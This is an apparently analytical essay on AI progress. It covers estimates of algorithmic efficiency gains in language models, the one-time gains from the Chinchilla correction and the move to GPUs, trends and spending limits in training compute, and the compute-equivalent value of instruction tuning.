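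$$L = \frac{A}{(N e^{at})^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(D e^{bt})^{\beta}}$$

Here t is the date in years, and a and b are the yearly growth rates of efficiency in using parameters and tokens. The formula leaves out the floor E, which could not be estimated reliably from the data. Since training compute is proportional to N times D, compute efficiency grows at a + b per year, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2/(a + b) years. The fitted values are about 0.06 for a and 0.90 for b, which gives a halving time of 8.7 months. Resampling the data gives a median halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months.

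By these figures, nearly all the progress came from getting more out of each token. Better algorithms and better text would both have this effect, and the fit cannot separate them. Even the division between a and b is uncertain, because neither is significantly different from zero, although their sum is.

The team also tried about 90 variants of the formula. Pooling the ten that best predicted held-out models gave a median halving time of 7.8 months and a wider interval, from 1.5 to 17.6 months. Epoch AI later recalculated the interval with newer data and got 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year, with the same central estimate of threefold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares the 8.4 months with a halving time of 9 months for image classification (interval 4 to 25 months). The two figures agree closely, but Ho's team took its method from the image study, so the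 image figure is not a fully independent check.

### A break test that ends in 2020

Ho and colleagues also tested whether the pace of progress had changed. For each cutoff year from 2016 to 2020, they estimated one halving time for models from before the cutoff and another for models from after it. Progress was faster after every cutoff, but usually only slightly. The difference was pronounced only for the cutoff at the start of 2017, the year the transformer appeared. The team found no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up but warned that the test was too weak to rule out a smaller one.

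This test could not have found an effect of Chinchilla. Its last cutoff is two years before the Chinchilla paper, and its data end in 2023, before many of the models built on Chinchilla's scaling rule had appeared. It also compares rates of progress, which a purely one-time gain would not change.

It would be hard to detect the gain even with a better test, because the gain is small compared with the trend. The 8-month halving time implies that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient over the whole period. A twofold gain is 7 percent of that on a logarithmic scale. It equals 8 months of progress, which is less than the uncertainty in the halving time.

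### Evidence from after 2022

Later studies mostly use benchmark scores, since developers of leading models rarely publish comparable losses. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines results for 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale. It assumes that capability rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute, and estimates the slope from three generations of Meta's Llama models, each trained with a single recipe at several sizes. It then counts any rise in capability beyond what compute explains as algorithmic progress.

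Among leading models, that unexplained part grew by 0.297 units a year. The slope was 0.168 units for each e-fold (2.7-fold) increase in compute, so the yearly efficiency gain was e^(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold. But the slope differed considerably between the three Llama generations, and plausible gains range from none to 50-fold a year.

The same study looked for a change in the growth rate of capability by fitting a line with one bend. The best fit puts the bend in April 2024, with growth of 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after. So the largest change was an acceleration two years after the Chinchilla paper and a few months before the first reasoning models. This evidence is weak, because the method also finds an acceleration in 38 percent of simulated histories that contain none. And because it looks for only one bend, it could have missed a smaller change in 2022.

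Three other estimates cover recent years:

- Epoch AI compares GPT-3 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b of 2025, which used about the same training compute and scores far higher on MMLU. The difference implies an efficiency gain of two- to fivefold a year.
- *The Price of Progress* (2025) starts from the prices of running open models, takes out the fall in hardware prices, and is left with about threefold a year. This is efficiency in running models, which can improve without any change in training.
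- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* follows the cheapest model so far to reach each level of capability, and finds that the training compute required halves every two months.

The 60-fold figure probably overstates progress in training. A small model can learn from a larger model's answers, and Epoch AI points out that estimates of the small model's training compute usually leave out the compute that went into the larger one.

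None of these estimates is below the old central figure of threefold a year. Progress did not visibly slow after developers adopted Chinchilla's findings, which is consistent with a one-time gain followed by growth at the earlier rate. The evidence is thin, though, because the newer studies measure something other than loss on Wikipedia text, and several include gains from post-training. Epoch AI's guess, with post-training included, is about tenfold a year, and it would not be surprised by anything from twofold to fiftyfold.

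### Two changes behind most of the trend

A threefold yearly gain sounds like a steady stream of discoveries. Gundlach and colleagues went looking for them and found few.

They trained small transformers and removed one improvement at a time, such as a newer activation function, optimizer or way of encoding word order. Most improvements saved less than half the compute, and their combined gain was smaller than the product of their individual gains. Four changes made since 2017 gave a 1.33-fold gain together, compared with a product of 3.55. The full set of changes from the older LSTM to a modern transformer gave a 7.9-fold gain at this scale, compared with a product of 21.7. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, describes a similar experiment on a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters, in which three improvements that work at any scale gave about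 a 3.5-fold gain together.

Gundlach's team then asked how much of the gap the growth of compute could fill. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM widens as compute increases, so they extended the trend from their experiments to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which is their figure for a notable model in 2023. The latest version of the paper arrives at a total gain since 2012 of 3,360-fold, made up of three factors:

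| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformers trained by the 2020 rule | 352 | 72% |
| 2020 rule to Chinchilla's split | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else, including mixture of experts | 2.6 | 12% |

The transformer and Chinchilla account for 88 percent of the total. Chinchilla's share is probably too high, because the corrected constants cut its factor to 2.3, or about 10 percent of the total. The team calculated the transformer's factor of 352 by dividing the combined gain by Chinchilla's factor, so a smaller Chinchilla factor makes the transformer's larger and leaves the total unchanged.

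Earlier versions of the paper gave different figures. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by the research organisation Forethought, summarises one with a total of 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025. The figures in every version depend heavily on extrapolation, because the experiments stop at least four orders of magnitude short of 2023 compute. If the difference between the two slopes were 25 percent smaller or larger, the latest total would range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. That range assumes the perturbed curve still passes through the loss measured at small scale. Without that constraint, the total could be anything from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold.

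Ho and colleagues found a much smaller role for the transformer. They credit it with a 7.2-fold gain, about a fifth of all progress, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. In their formula, the transformer lowers the loss by a fixed proportion, so its gain barely changes with scale, from 6.6-fold at 10²² FLOP to 7.2-fold at 10²⁵. Gundlach's experiments are better evidence on how the gain changes with scale, because they compared the two designs directly and the gap grew with compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats the bias towards large scales as conclusively shown. Epoch AI is more cautious about relying so heavily on one small experiment, and that caution is justified for the exact numbers.

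The two-change account might credit ordinary research with too much of the progress. The table counts mixture of experts as a fixed twofold gain, but Forethought cites two studies that estimate gains of 7-fold at 10²² FLOP and 20-fold at 10²⁰, and in both the advantage grows with compute. If these estimates are right, mixture of experts should count as a third one-time change.

### The yardstick sets the rate

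When gains grow with compute, the measured rate of progress also depends on the reference method. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that, for mixture-of-experts transformers that differ only in compute, efficiency rises about 63 percent a year when compared with LSTMs but does not rise when compared with ordinary transformers.

The Chinchilla correction produces the same illusion by itself. M(C) is 3.4 at 10²² FLOP and 18 at 10²⁴. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the rate that Gundlach's team uses for notable models, it takes a little over three years to get from the first budget to the second. Even if nobody discovered anything after March 2022, efficiency would rise by about 65 percent a year over that time relative to transformers that follow the 2020 rule. It would not change relative to models that already use Chinchilla's split.

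The same history can therefore show little progress or rapid progress, depending on the compute level at which it is measured. For the 8-month trend, Forethought recalculated the earlier version's figures with compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The total gain from 2017 to 2025 falls from 21,400-fold to 155-fold, and the halving time rises from about 7 months to about 13. Most of the remaining 155-fold gain comes from the switch to the transformer.

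The essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* draws the strongest conclusion from this. It argues that the 8-month trend is mostly an artefact of two switches whose gains grew as compute did, and that the core learning methods have otherwise improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. It tests this account on nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training nanochat costs $73, while training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, a 600-fold fall in seven years, or a halving every 9 months. The essay explains the fall without any 8-month trend in algorithms, attributing 6-fold to cheaper hardware, 5-fold to learning methods, 2.5-fold to better use of the chips and 8-fold to better data. These factors are guesses chosen to fit the total, so the test shows little more than that the account is possible.

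### Better algorithms, or better text?

The 8-month figure may itself be biased. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that Ho's formula assumes every developer has the same algorithms on the same date. In reality some have better algorithms, which may affect how much text they train on. If they train on more, the fit attributes some of the algorithms' effect to the data and understates algorithmic progress. If they train on less because their algorithms need less data, the fit overstates it.

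The error could be large, and its direction is unknown. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45 percent a year looked like 16.5 percent in one case and 93 percent in the other. He also compares the exponent on tokens in Ho's fit, about 0.04, with the 0.37 that experiments find. The rate of progress is one estimated number divided by this exponent, so replacing 0.04 with 0.37 would cut the estimated rate to about a ninth. He calls this a first pass, and the gap between the exponents has other explanations. Ho's team notes that most of its models used little compute, a range in which the Kaplan and Chinchilla scaling laws are hard to tell apart.

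If progress really were nine times slower, Chinchilla's twofold gain would have put the field about six years ahead instead of 8 months.

Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, thinks that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from better data. He observes that Qwen3 has almost the same design and training set-up as Llama 2 yet performs vastly better, which he attributes to its data. By his account, architectures and core training methods hardly changed between 2022 and 2024, while developers replaced raw web pages with text selected or generated for the skills they test. This is his judgment from experience, and he proposes testing it by training old and new recipes on old and new data with the same compute.

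Patel and Han ran a version of that experiment in 2026. They took one public model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained combinations of them with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of by loss, because loss is not comparable between models trained on different text. Better data raised efficiency 12-fold over the period, and better recipes raised it 3.7-fold. With both improvements together, efficiency rose 1.57-fold a year, so the compute needed to reach a given score halved about every 18 months.

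That is only half the speed of the 8-month trend, and the paper gives several possible reasons. The experiment used 10¹⁹ FLOP, compared with 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3, so it misses improvements that matter only at large scale or with long documents. It also leaves out synthetic text and material written by paid experts. The advantage of data over recipes may not hold at larger scale, because small models benefit most from careful selection, while a large model can learn from a much greater volume of mediocre text. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the data helped at small compute budgets and hurt at large ones.

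The split matters for the question of bounds because data selection has its own limit. Most of the collections that Patel and Han tested are selections from the same archive of web pages, Common Crawl, and they describe the gains from more careful selection as using up a finite stock. Developers can extend the stock by paying experts or generating new text, but neither Patel and Han nor Millidge measured how far generated text can extend it.

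## Did the gains from moving to GPUs run out?

The switch to GPUs, a decade before Chinchilla, made operations faster and cheaper but didn't reduce the number needed, so its compute-equivalent gain is 1 by definition. Researchers could get the speed-up from switching only once. Yet training compute has grown about three times as fast since 2010 as it did before, which makes GPUs the hardest of the precedents to classify.

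### Why neural networks suit graphics chips

Each unit in a neural network multiplies its inputs by a set of parameters and adds up the products. For a whole layer and a batch of examples, this means multiplying two large tables of numbers, called matrices. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices takes a billion multiplications, none of which depends on the result of another.

An ordinary processor, or CPU, has a few powerful cores, and much of the chip's area goes to storing recent data and scheduling instructions. That helps with varied work but does little for a billion identical multiplications. Graphics chips calculate the colours of millions of pixels with the same few formulas, so their designers filled them with arithmetic units instead. Nvidia's GTX 280, a card sold to video-game players, had 240 small cores.

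Training a network takes many small steps, each starting from the parameters the previous step produced. This makes it hard to give different steps to different machines, as Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) point out in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*. A GPU avoids the problem by splitting up the arithmetic within each step.

Researchers had trained small networks on GPUs by 2005, but the speed-ups were modest and the programming was difficult. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues explain in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010) that until 2007 programmers had to translate the whole calculation into graphics operations. That year Nvidia released CUDA, which let people program its chips in a language similar to C.

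Even with CUDA, a carelessly written program gained nothing from running on a GPU. When Raina's team multiplied two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices on a GPU, the job took about 20 milliseconds. Only 0.5 percent of that time was spent on arithmetic, and the rest was spent moving numbers to and from the card. The team solved this by keeping the parameters in the card's memory throughout training and sending examples over in large batches.

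There was also little demand. Many researchers had moved to other methods, such as support vector machines, and doubted that deep (many-layered) networks would learn well with the standard training algorithm. Few had a network large enough to need a GPU, partly because they could not train such a network without one.

### Three demonstrations

Raina and colleagues compared a GTX 280 GPU with a dual-core CPU in the same computer by training the building block of a deep belief network, which learns patterns from unlabelled examples. The GPU was 13 times faster with 0.6 million parameters and 73 times faster with 45 million. At the larger size, it processed a million examples in 29 minutes, while the CPU needed almost 35 hours. With the GPU, the team could train a full network of 100 million parameters in about a day instead of several weeks. The published networks they listed for comparison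 had fewer than 4 million parameters.

The speed-up grew with scale mainly because the CPU slowed down much more than the GPU did on large networks. When the network grew ninefold, from 4 million to 37 million parameters, the CPU's time per example rose 31-fold and the GPU's only 7.5-fold. The speed-up was smaller for other models and methods, at about 10-fold for a network in which each unit received input from only a patch of the image, and 5- to 15-fold for sparse coding, a different learning method.

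Cireşan's team used the same card to train plain networks on MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing. The GPU ran the training algorithm 40 times faster than the CPU. Their best network had 12 million parameters and trained for 114 hours, which would have been about six months at a fortieth of the speed. It misread 35 test digits, or 0.35 percent. That was only four or five fewer than the previous records of 0.39 and 0.40 percent, but the earlier teams had used more complicated methods. Cireşan's team used an old algorithm, many slightly distorted copies of the images, and far more computation.

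*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) persuaded the wider field. It described AlexNet, a network with 60 million parameters that learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories from 1.2 million examples. Training took five to six days on two GTX 580 GPUs. In that year's ImageNet competition, the right label was missing from AlexNet's five best guesses for 15.3 percent of the test images, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. The GPUs were only partly responsible, since the team also used a newer activation function and a new way to stop the network from memorising its examples. But the researchers expected faster GPUs and larger datasets alone to improve the results further.

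### The switch, the later chips and the bill

The switch from CPUs to GPUs was a one-time gain in the strict sense, unlike the later improvement in chips and rise in spending. A team that moved its training from a CPU to a GPU got a speed-up of 5 to 73 times and could not make the same switch again. Accounts of the GPU era often merge these three developments.

Chip designers then adapted the hardware to neural networks. A full-precision operation uses 32 bits for each number, but networks also work with less precise numbers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 with 16 bits. Google designed its tensor processing units (TPUs) for machine learning. Nvidia added tensor cores, circuits that multiply small matrices, to its GPUs.

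*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022) gives figures for Nvidia's 2020 A100 chip that indicate how much this specialisation mattered. At full precision, the A100 performs 19.5 trillion operations a second, about 12 times as many as one of AlexNet's cards. Developers training a large language model at lower precision have got 163 trillion out of it. (Counts of training compute treat low-precision and full-precision operations alike, so the extra operations count as more compute.) Lohn and Musser thought that the gains from lowering precision were also nearly exhausted, because a model gets worse if its arithmetic is too imprecise. At full precision, the A100 offered only 5 percent more operations per dollar than Nvidia's 2017 chip.

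Chips have improved further since then. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that performance per dollar has grown 49 percent a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. Lohn and Musser cite an average of one doubling every 2.3 years since the 1940s. Hardware has therefore been getting cheaper only slightly faster than it did before anyone trained networks on GPUs.

Most of the growth in training compute has come from higher spending. According to Epoch AI, training compute for frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, while training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for almost four fifths of the growth in compute and cheaper compute for the rest. Epoch AI also attributes the growth since 2018 to three factors. Each year, chips became 1.41 times faster, developers used 1.69 times as many of them,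 and training runs lasted 1.53 times as long.

### Training compute since 1952

OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, which later papers cite as *AI and Compute*, gave the first well-known estimate of how fast training compute was growing. It covered 15 prominent systems, from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, in 2017. Over those five years, the compute used in the largest training runs rose 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months. A later addendum found that from 1959 to 2012, compute had doubled about every two years.

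*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) collected 123 systems from 1952 to 2022 and found that training compute doubled about every 21 months before 2010 and every 5.7 months afterwards. The early figure is based on only 19 systems. The paper dates the change to 2010 because researchers were already training large models on GPUs by then, but dating it to AlexNet in 2012 barely alters the result.

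Over the period OpenAI studied, Sevilla's larger dataset gives a doubling time of 3.7 months, so the two studies agree on the growth rate for those years but interpret it differently. Sevilla and colleagues think that companies began to train a separate class of very large models in late 2015, starting with AlphaGo, and that OpenAI fitted a single trend line to both classes. The compute of these large models started about a hundred times above the existing trend and then doubled only every 10 months. They cite an earlier finding that GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero three years before. They caution that they first picked out the large models by eye.

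Epoch AI, the research group that Sevilla went on to lead, extended the series in 2024 and estimated that the training compute of notable models had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. Among the ten largest models at any time, it found that growth slowed around 2018, to 4.2-fold a year.

| Series | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, older systems | 1959–2012 | about 24 months | 1.4-fold |
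| OpenAI, largest runs | 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | 11.5-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues, all systems | 1952–2010 | 21 months | 1.5-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues, ordinary systems | 2010–2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues, very large systems | 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3-fold |
| Epoch AI, notable models | 2010–2024 | 5.9 months | 4.1-fold |
| Epoch AI, ten largest models | 2018–2024 | 5.8 months | 4.2-fold |
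| Epoch AI, frontier language models | 2020–2026 | 5.2 months | 5-fold |

Epoch AI suggests that the slowdown around 2018 may have happened because experiments in the early 2010s were small compared with the compute already available. Researchers could scale up quickly on clusters of ordinary GPUs until they reached about 10²² FLOP, but beyond that they needed large purpose-built clusters. If so, the earlier rapid growth was a catch-up phase. Epoch AI is not confident in this explanation, and the size of the slowdown depends on how AlphaGo, which spent most of its compute on simulated games, is treated. Even after the slowdown, growth was almost three times as fast as before 2010.

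### The jump in language models

Language models went through a clearer catch-up phase. Ho and colleagues describe a sharp rise in their training compute around 2018 and 2019, followed by a return to the earlier growth rate. They present this as a stylised picture, but Epoch AI's statistical fits support a similar pattern. Training compute for notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year between June 2017 and May 2024. For the ten largest, growth slowed to 5-fold a year around mid-2020, about when GPT-3 appeared, although the break could fall anywhere from April 2019 to December 2021.

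Language models had started out using far less compute than the largest game-playing systems. OpenAI estimated that training the first transformer, published in June 2017, took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, or about 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. (A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day.) GPT-3 used about 40,000 times as much less than three years later. By then language models had caught up, and after that their compute could grow only as fast as the largest budgets did.

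Starting from the first transformer exaggerates the jump, because it was a small training run even for its time. By OpenAI's rough estimate, Google used 79 petaflop/s-days on a translation system in 2016, almost 900 times as much. Still, the slowdown in 2020 came while developers were becoming more enthusiastic about large models, which suggests that they were limited by how much compute they could assemble.

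### Chips or money?

Before 2010, researchers underused parallel arithmetic, missing a speedup of about 5 to 73 times, depending on the model. They could gain from switching to GPUs only once, so the gain was as bounded as that from the Chinchilla correction, although several times larger. Progress after Chinchilla continued at about its old rate, as far as anyone can measure, but after the move to GPUs, growth in training compute rose from 1.5-fold a year to more than 4-fold.

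The speed-up itself cannot explain this for long. Growth of 4.3-fold a year gains a factor of 2.9 each year on the pre-2010 trend. Even a 73-fold speed-up would account for only four years of such growth if researchers had otherwise kept to the old trend, and the faster growth has now lasted about sixteen. (Algorithms cannot explain it either, since they reduce the compute that a result needs. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute by 2019.)

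One could object that GPUs were incidental, and that compute grew because money and talent poured into the field. There is good evidence that money mattered. Sevilla's team attributes the very large models to a sudden change in funding, and cites a rough estimate of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero. OpenAI concluded in 2018 that compute grew mainly because researchers found ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* distinguishes "scaling up" with GPUs from "scaling out" over many machines. Researchers could switch from CPUs to GPUs only once, but they could keep adding machines as long as they could afford them and get them to work together.

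Excitement alone had not had this effect before, however. Artificial intelligence went through several booms and slumps between 1959 and 2012, and OpenAI found that they made little difference to the growth of training compute. The most plausible reason for the change is that GPUs made large networks practical, large networks gave better results, and those results made it worth paying for still larger ones. This explanation is hard to test because there is no other field that had the money but not the chips. Still, it explains the timing of the faster growth better than enthusiasm alone, and it also explains better than the GPU speed-up alone why that growth lasted as long as it did.

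If it is right, a bounded gain can lead to a long period of faster growth when it reveals that another input, in this case spending, was too low. That period must still end, because training spending cannot outgrow the economy forever.

### The limit on spending

Lohn and Musser, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calculated how long training compute could keep doubling every 3.4 months. At the cloud prices of the time, a run on that trend would have cost over $450 million at the end of 2021 and more than US GDP by June 2026. If compute per dollar had doubled every two years, the cost would still have passed US GDP by May 2027. Chips would have run out sooner, since by the end of 2025 a single model would have needed every accelerator in every data centre for three years. Lohn and Musser also noted that large models have to be split over many chips,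 and the traffic between the chips slows down training.

They concluded that the trend would break within two or three years and might already have broken. GPT-3 had used about 3,600 petaflop/s-days, while staying on the trend would have taken 20,000. They were right. The largest training run Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026 was for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. It used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Extending the 3.4-month trend to that date gives about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, a thousand times more.

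But Lohn and Musser also expected progress to depend less on scale, and CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* later suggested that demand for the largest models was slowing. That has not happened. Compute for frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (November 2026) estimates that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending is growing 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold. Lohn and Musser were right that growth of more than 11-fold a year was impossible, but 5-fold growth was possible, and the lower rate postponed the limit by years.

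Growth in compute is now closer to several limits. At 4-fold a year, Anthropic's spending would rise from its current annual rate of about $40 billion to $1 trillion in early 2029. Epoch AI estimates the whole industry's capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year, and thinks a faster build-out would require dramatic changes in the economy. Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in compute since 2018. Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and expects frontier training runs to reach that length around 2027 (range 2025 to 2029). Developers could compensate by using more chips.

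The supply of chips sets a broader limit. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, while the compute in a frontier training run is growing about 5-fold. The share of the world's AI compute used by one such run therefore roughly doubles every year. By the earlier definition this is a catch-up phase, and it has lasted a long time because the share started out very small.

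When the share stops rising, growth in training compute should slow to about 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which chip sales are growing. That rate depends on buyers spending more every year. If their spending levelled off too, growth would come only from better chips, at about 1.5-fold a year, which is almost exactly how fast training compute grew before 2010.

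## What did instruction tuning gain, and where did it stop?

GPUs and the Chinchilla rule changed how developers bought and divided compute. Instruction tuning needed very little compute and relied instead on people's written examples and judgments of how a model should answer, which developers had barely used.

A pretrained model continues text, so it may answer a request with more text of the same kind. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more story prompts. The same model wrote the story after OpenAI trained it to follow instructions. Only a tiny part of that training was in languages other than English, so the model's ability to write French must have come from pretraining.

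### Worked examples

Instruction tuning is a form of fine-tuning, the continued training of an already trained model on a smaller, selected set of text. Developers pair written requests with good answers and adjust the model's parameters to make it more likely to produce those answers.

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) built examples from 62 existing datasets for tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis, using ten templates per dataset that stated the task in ordinary words. They tuned a 137-billion-parameter Google model on the mixture and called the result FLAN. To test whether it had learned to follow instructions in general, they grouped the datasets into 12 clusters of similar tasks and tested FLAN only on clusters they had left out of the tuning.

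FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model saw any solved examples of the task. On 10 of them, FLAN without examples also beat GPT-3 with a few. The instructions mattered, because models tuned on the same data without them did much worse on new tasks.

The tuning ran for 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens, or about 246 million tokens in total. The pretraining text had 2.49 trillion tokens. If the model went through that text once, tuning took about 0.01 percent of the pretraining compute.

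FLAN beat the untuned model on only three of seven tests that only require finishing a sentence, which pretraining already teaches. Instruction tuning also made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks.

### Learning from preferences

It is often easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one. OpenAI's InstructGPT used both kinds of human work, from a team of about 40 contractors:

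1. The contractors wrote good answers to requests, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. This set had about 13,000 requests.
2. The contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, for about 33,000 requests. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which answer people would prefer.
3. The tuned model answered about 31,000 further requests, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning procedure adjusted the parameters to raise the scores.

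People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time, and still 71 percent of the time when GPT-3's prompt included a few examples of instructions being followed. InstructGPT also made up facts about half as often as GPT-3 (21 percent against 41) on tasks where the answer should come only from the supplied text.

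Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. Imitation took 4.9 and reinforcement learning 60, so together they used about 1.8 percent as much compute as pretraining. Davidson and colleagues estimate only 0.31 percent. Nearly all the difference is in the reinforcement learning step. They count the tokens of each answer once, while OpenAI's figure also includes the pretraining text that it mixed in to protect the model's other skills. Either way, the share is tiny because a few tens of thousands of requests amount to very little text, and the main expense was people's time.

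The basic version of InstructGPT's training method made the model worse at translation and some reading comprehension tests. Mixing in pretraining text reversed much of the decline, but InstructGPT still scored below GPT-3 on several of these tests.

### Between 3,900-fold and nothing

Davidson's team converted these results into compute-equivalent gains by comparing them with GPT-3 models of different sizes. OpenAI trained all of those models on 300 billion tokens, so their training compute is proportional to their number of parameters. In ratings of how well models followed requests, imitation beat a carefully prompted GPT-3 by a margin equivalent to more than a 30-fold increase in compute. Reinforcement learning then added the equivalent of a further increase of more than 130-fold, for a combined gain of more than 3,900-fold.

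The team calls this figure overly optimistic, because the ratings measure what the reinforcement learning was training for. Multiplying the gains is also doubtful, since combined improvements usually yield less than the product of the separate ones. On three standard benchmarks, one of truthfulness and two of summarising, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, a gain of more than 130 times in parameter count. On many other benchmarks there was no gain.

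Davidson's team also warns that the comparison models may have had a poor split between parameters and tokens. This barely changes the compute ratio between the 1.3-billion-parameter and 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3, because by the corrected Chinchilla formula both used about 1.6 times more compute than necessary.

More seriously, the measure breaks down where extra pretraining hardly helps. A larger text predictor is only slightly better at responding to a request instead of just continuing the text, so matching a small amount of tuning takes an enormous amount of compute. A gain of 3,900 partly reflects how little pretraining helps with that task.

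*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that between GPT-2 and GPT-4, training compute grew about 10,000-fold and pretraining efficiency about 80-fold, for a combined gain of 800,000-fold. With post-training included, it puts the total closer to ten million-fold, which implies a factor of about 12 from post-training. It notes that most of the post-training improvements came between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

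The table converts these gains into months of progress at the 8-month halving time that Ho and colleagues estimated for pretraining algorithms.

| What the gain measures | Compute-equivalent gain | Months of progress |
|---|---|---|
| People's ratings of how well the model follows requests | more than 3,900 | more than 95 |
| Benchmarks of truthfulness and summarising | more than 130 | more than 56 |
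| All post-training, GPT-2 to GPT-4 | about 12 | about 29 |
| Many standard benchmarks | 1 | 0 |

The factor of 12 is the most useful of these to compare with Chinchilla's twofold gain, although it is a rough judgment and covers more than instruction tuning. The gain might even be negative if measured by loss. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that as a model was tuned on instructions, its answers got better but its predictions of held-out text got worse.

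### More tasks

In Wei and colleagues' experiment, FLAN's results were still improving after they had added all seven available clusters of tasks, so other teams collected more. By late 2022 Google had a collection of 1,836 tasks, which Chung and colleagues (2022) used to tune PaLM, producing Flan-PaLM. In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) tested the same collection on five sizes of T5, a smaller Google model, which let them vary both the number of tasks and the size of the model.

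On MMLU, which was not part of the tuning, each doubling of the number of tuning tasks raised scores by roughly the same amount. Only the smallest model's scores peaked before it reached the full set of tasks. On tasks that were part of the tuning, scores peaked at around 200 tasks and then declined as more tasks had to share the model's capacity. The larger models peaked later and declined less.

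*Super-NaturalInstructions* (2022) found the same logarithmic pattern and measured how the number of tasks trades off against model size. A T5 model tuned on 757 tasks scored 48.0 on a measure of overlap with reference answers, and one about four times larger scored 48.4 after tuning on 128. Six times as many tasks therefore raised the score about as much as a fourfold increase in model size. However, in *OPT-IML* (2022), adding more categories of task tended to lower scores when the prompt included a few solved examples.

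Better recipes helped, as did more tasks. Longpre's team tuned the same 3-billion-parameter T5 on the 2021 and 2022 FLAN collections. It scored 41.4 on MMLU with the first and 50.3 with the second. Inverting tasks so that the model has to produce the question from the answer accounted for 8.6 points of the 2022 score. The 2022 version slightly outscored a 175-billion-parameter model that others had tuned on a different collection.

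### A thousand examples

Zhou's team instead looked for the smallest training set that would work. They made LIMA by fine-tuning Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 requests and answers that they had selected, about 750,000 tokens. In a comparison on 300 requests, people rated LIMA's answers as good as or better than GPT-4's 43 percent of the time. LIMA also did better than the same LLaMA model tuned on 52,000 lower-quality examples.

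In a separate LIMA test on a 7-billion-parameter model, using up to 16 times as many training examples did not improve the model's answers, but choosing examples with more varied requests and better answers did. Adding 30 conversations to LIMA's 1,000 examples raised the share of excellent replies in dialogue from 45 to 76 percent.

Based on these results, Zhou's team proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gets almost all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and that tuning mainly teaches it what style to answer in. If that is right, the gain from tuning has a low ceiling, and developers can reach it cheaply.

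The evidence for a plateau came from a chatbot's ratings of general helpfulness. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, instead scored models from three families on standard tests of mathematics, coding and reasoning. Performance kept rising with the number of tuning examples along a power law, and they call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". Style, however, saturated after about 100 examples, according to a summary of their work in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026).

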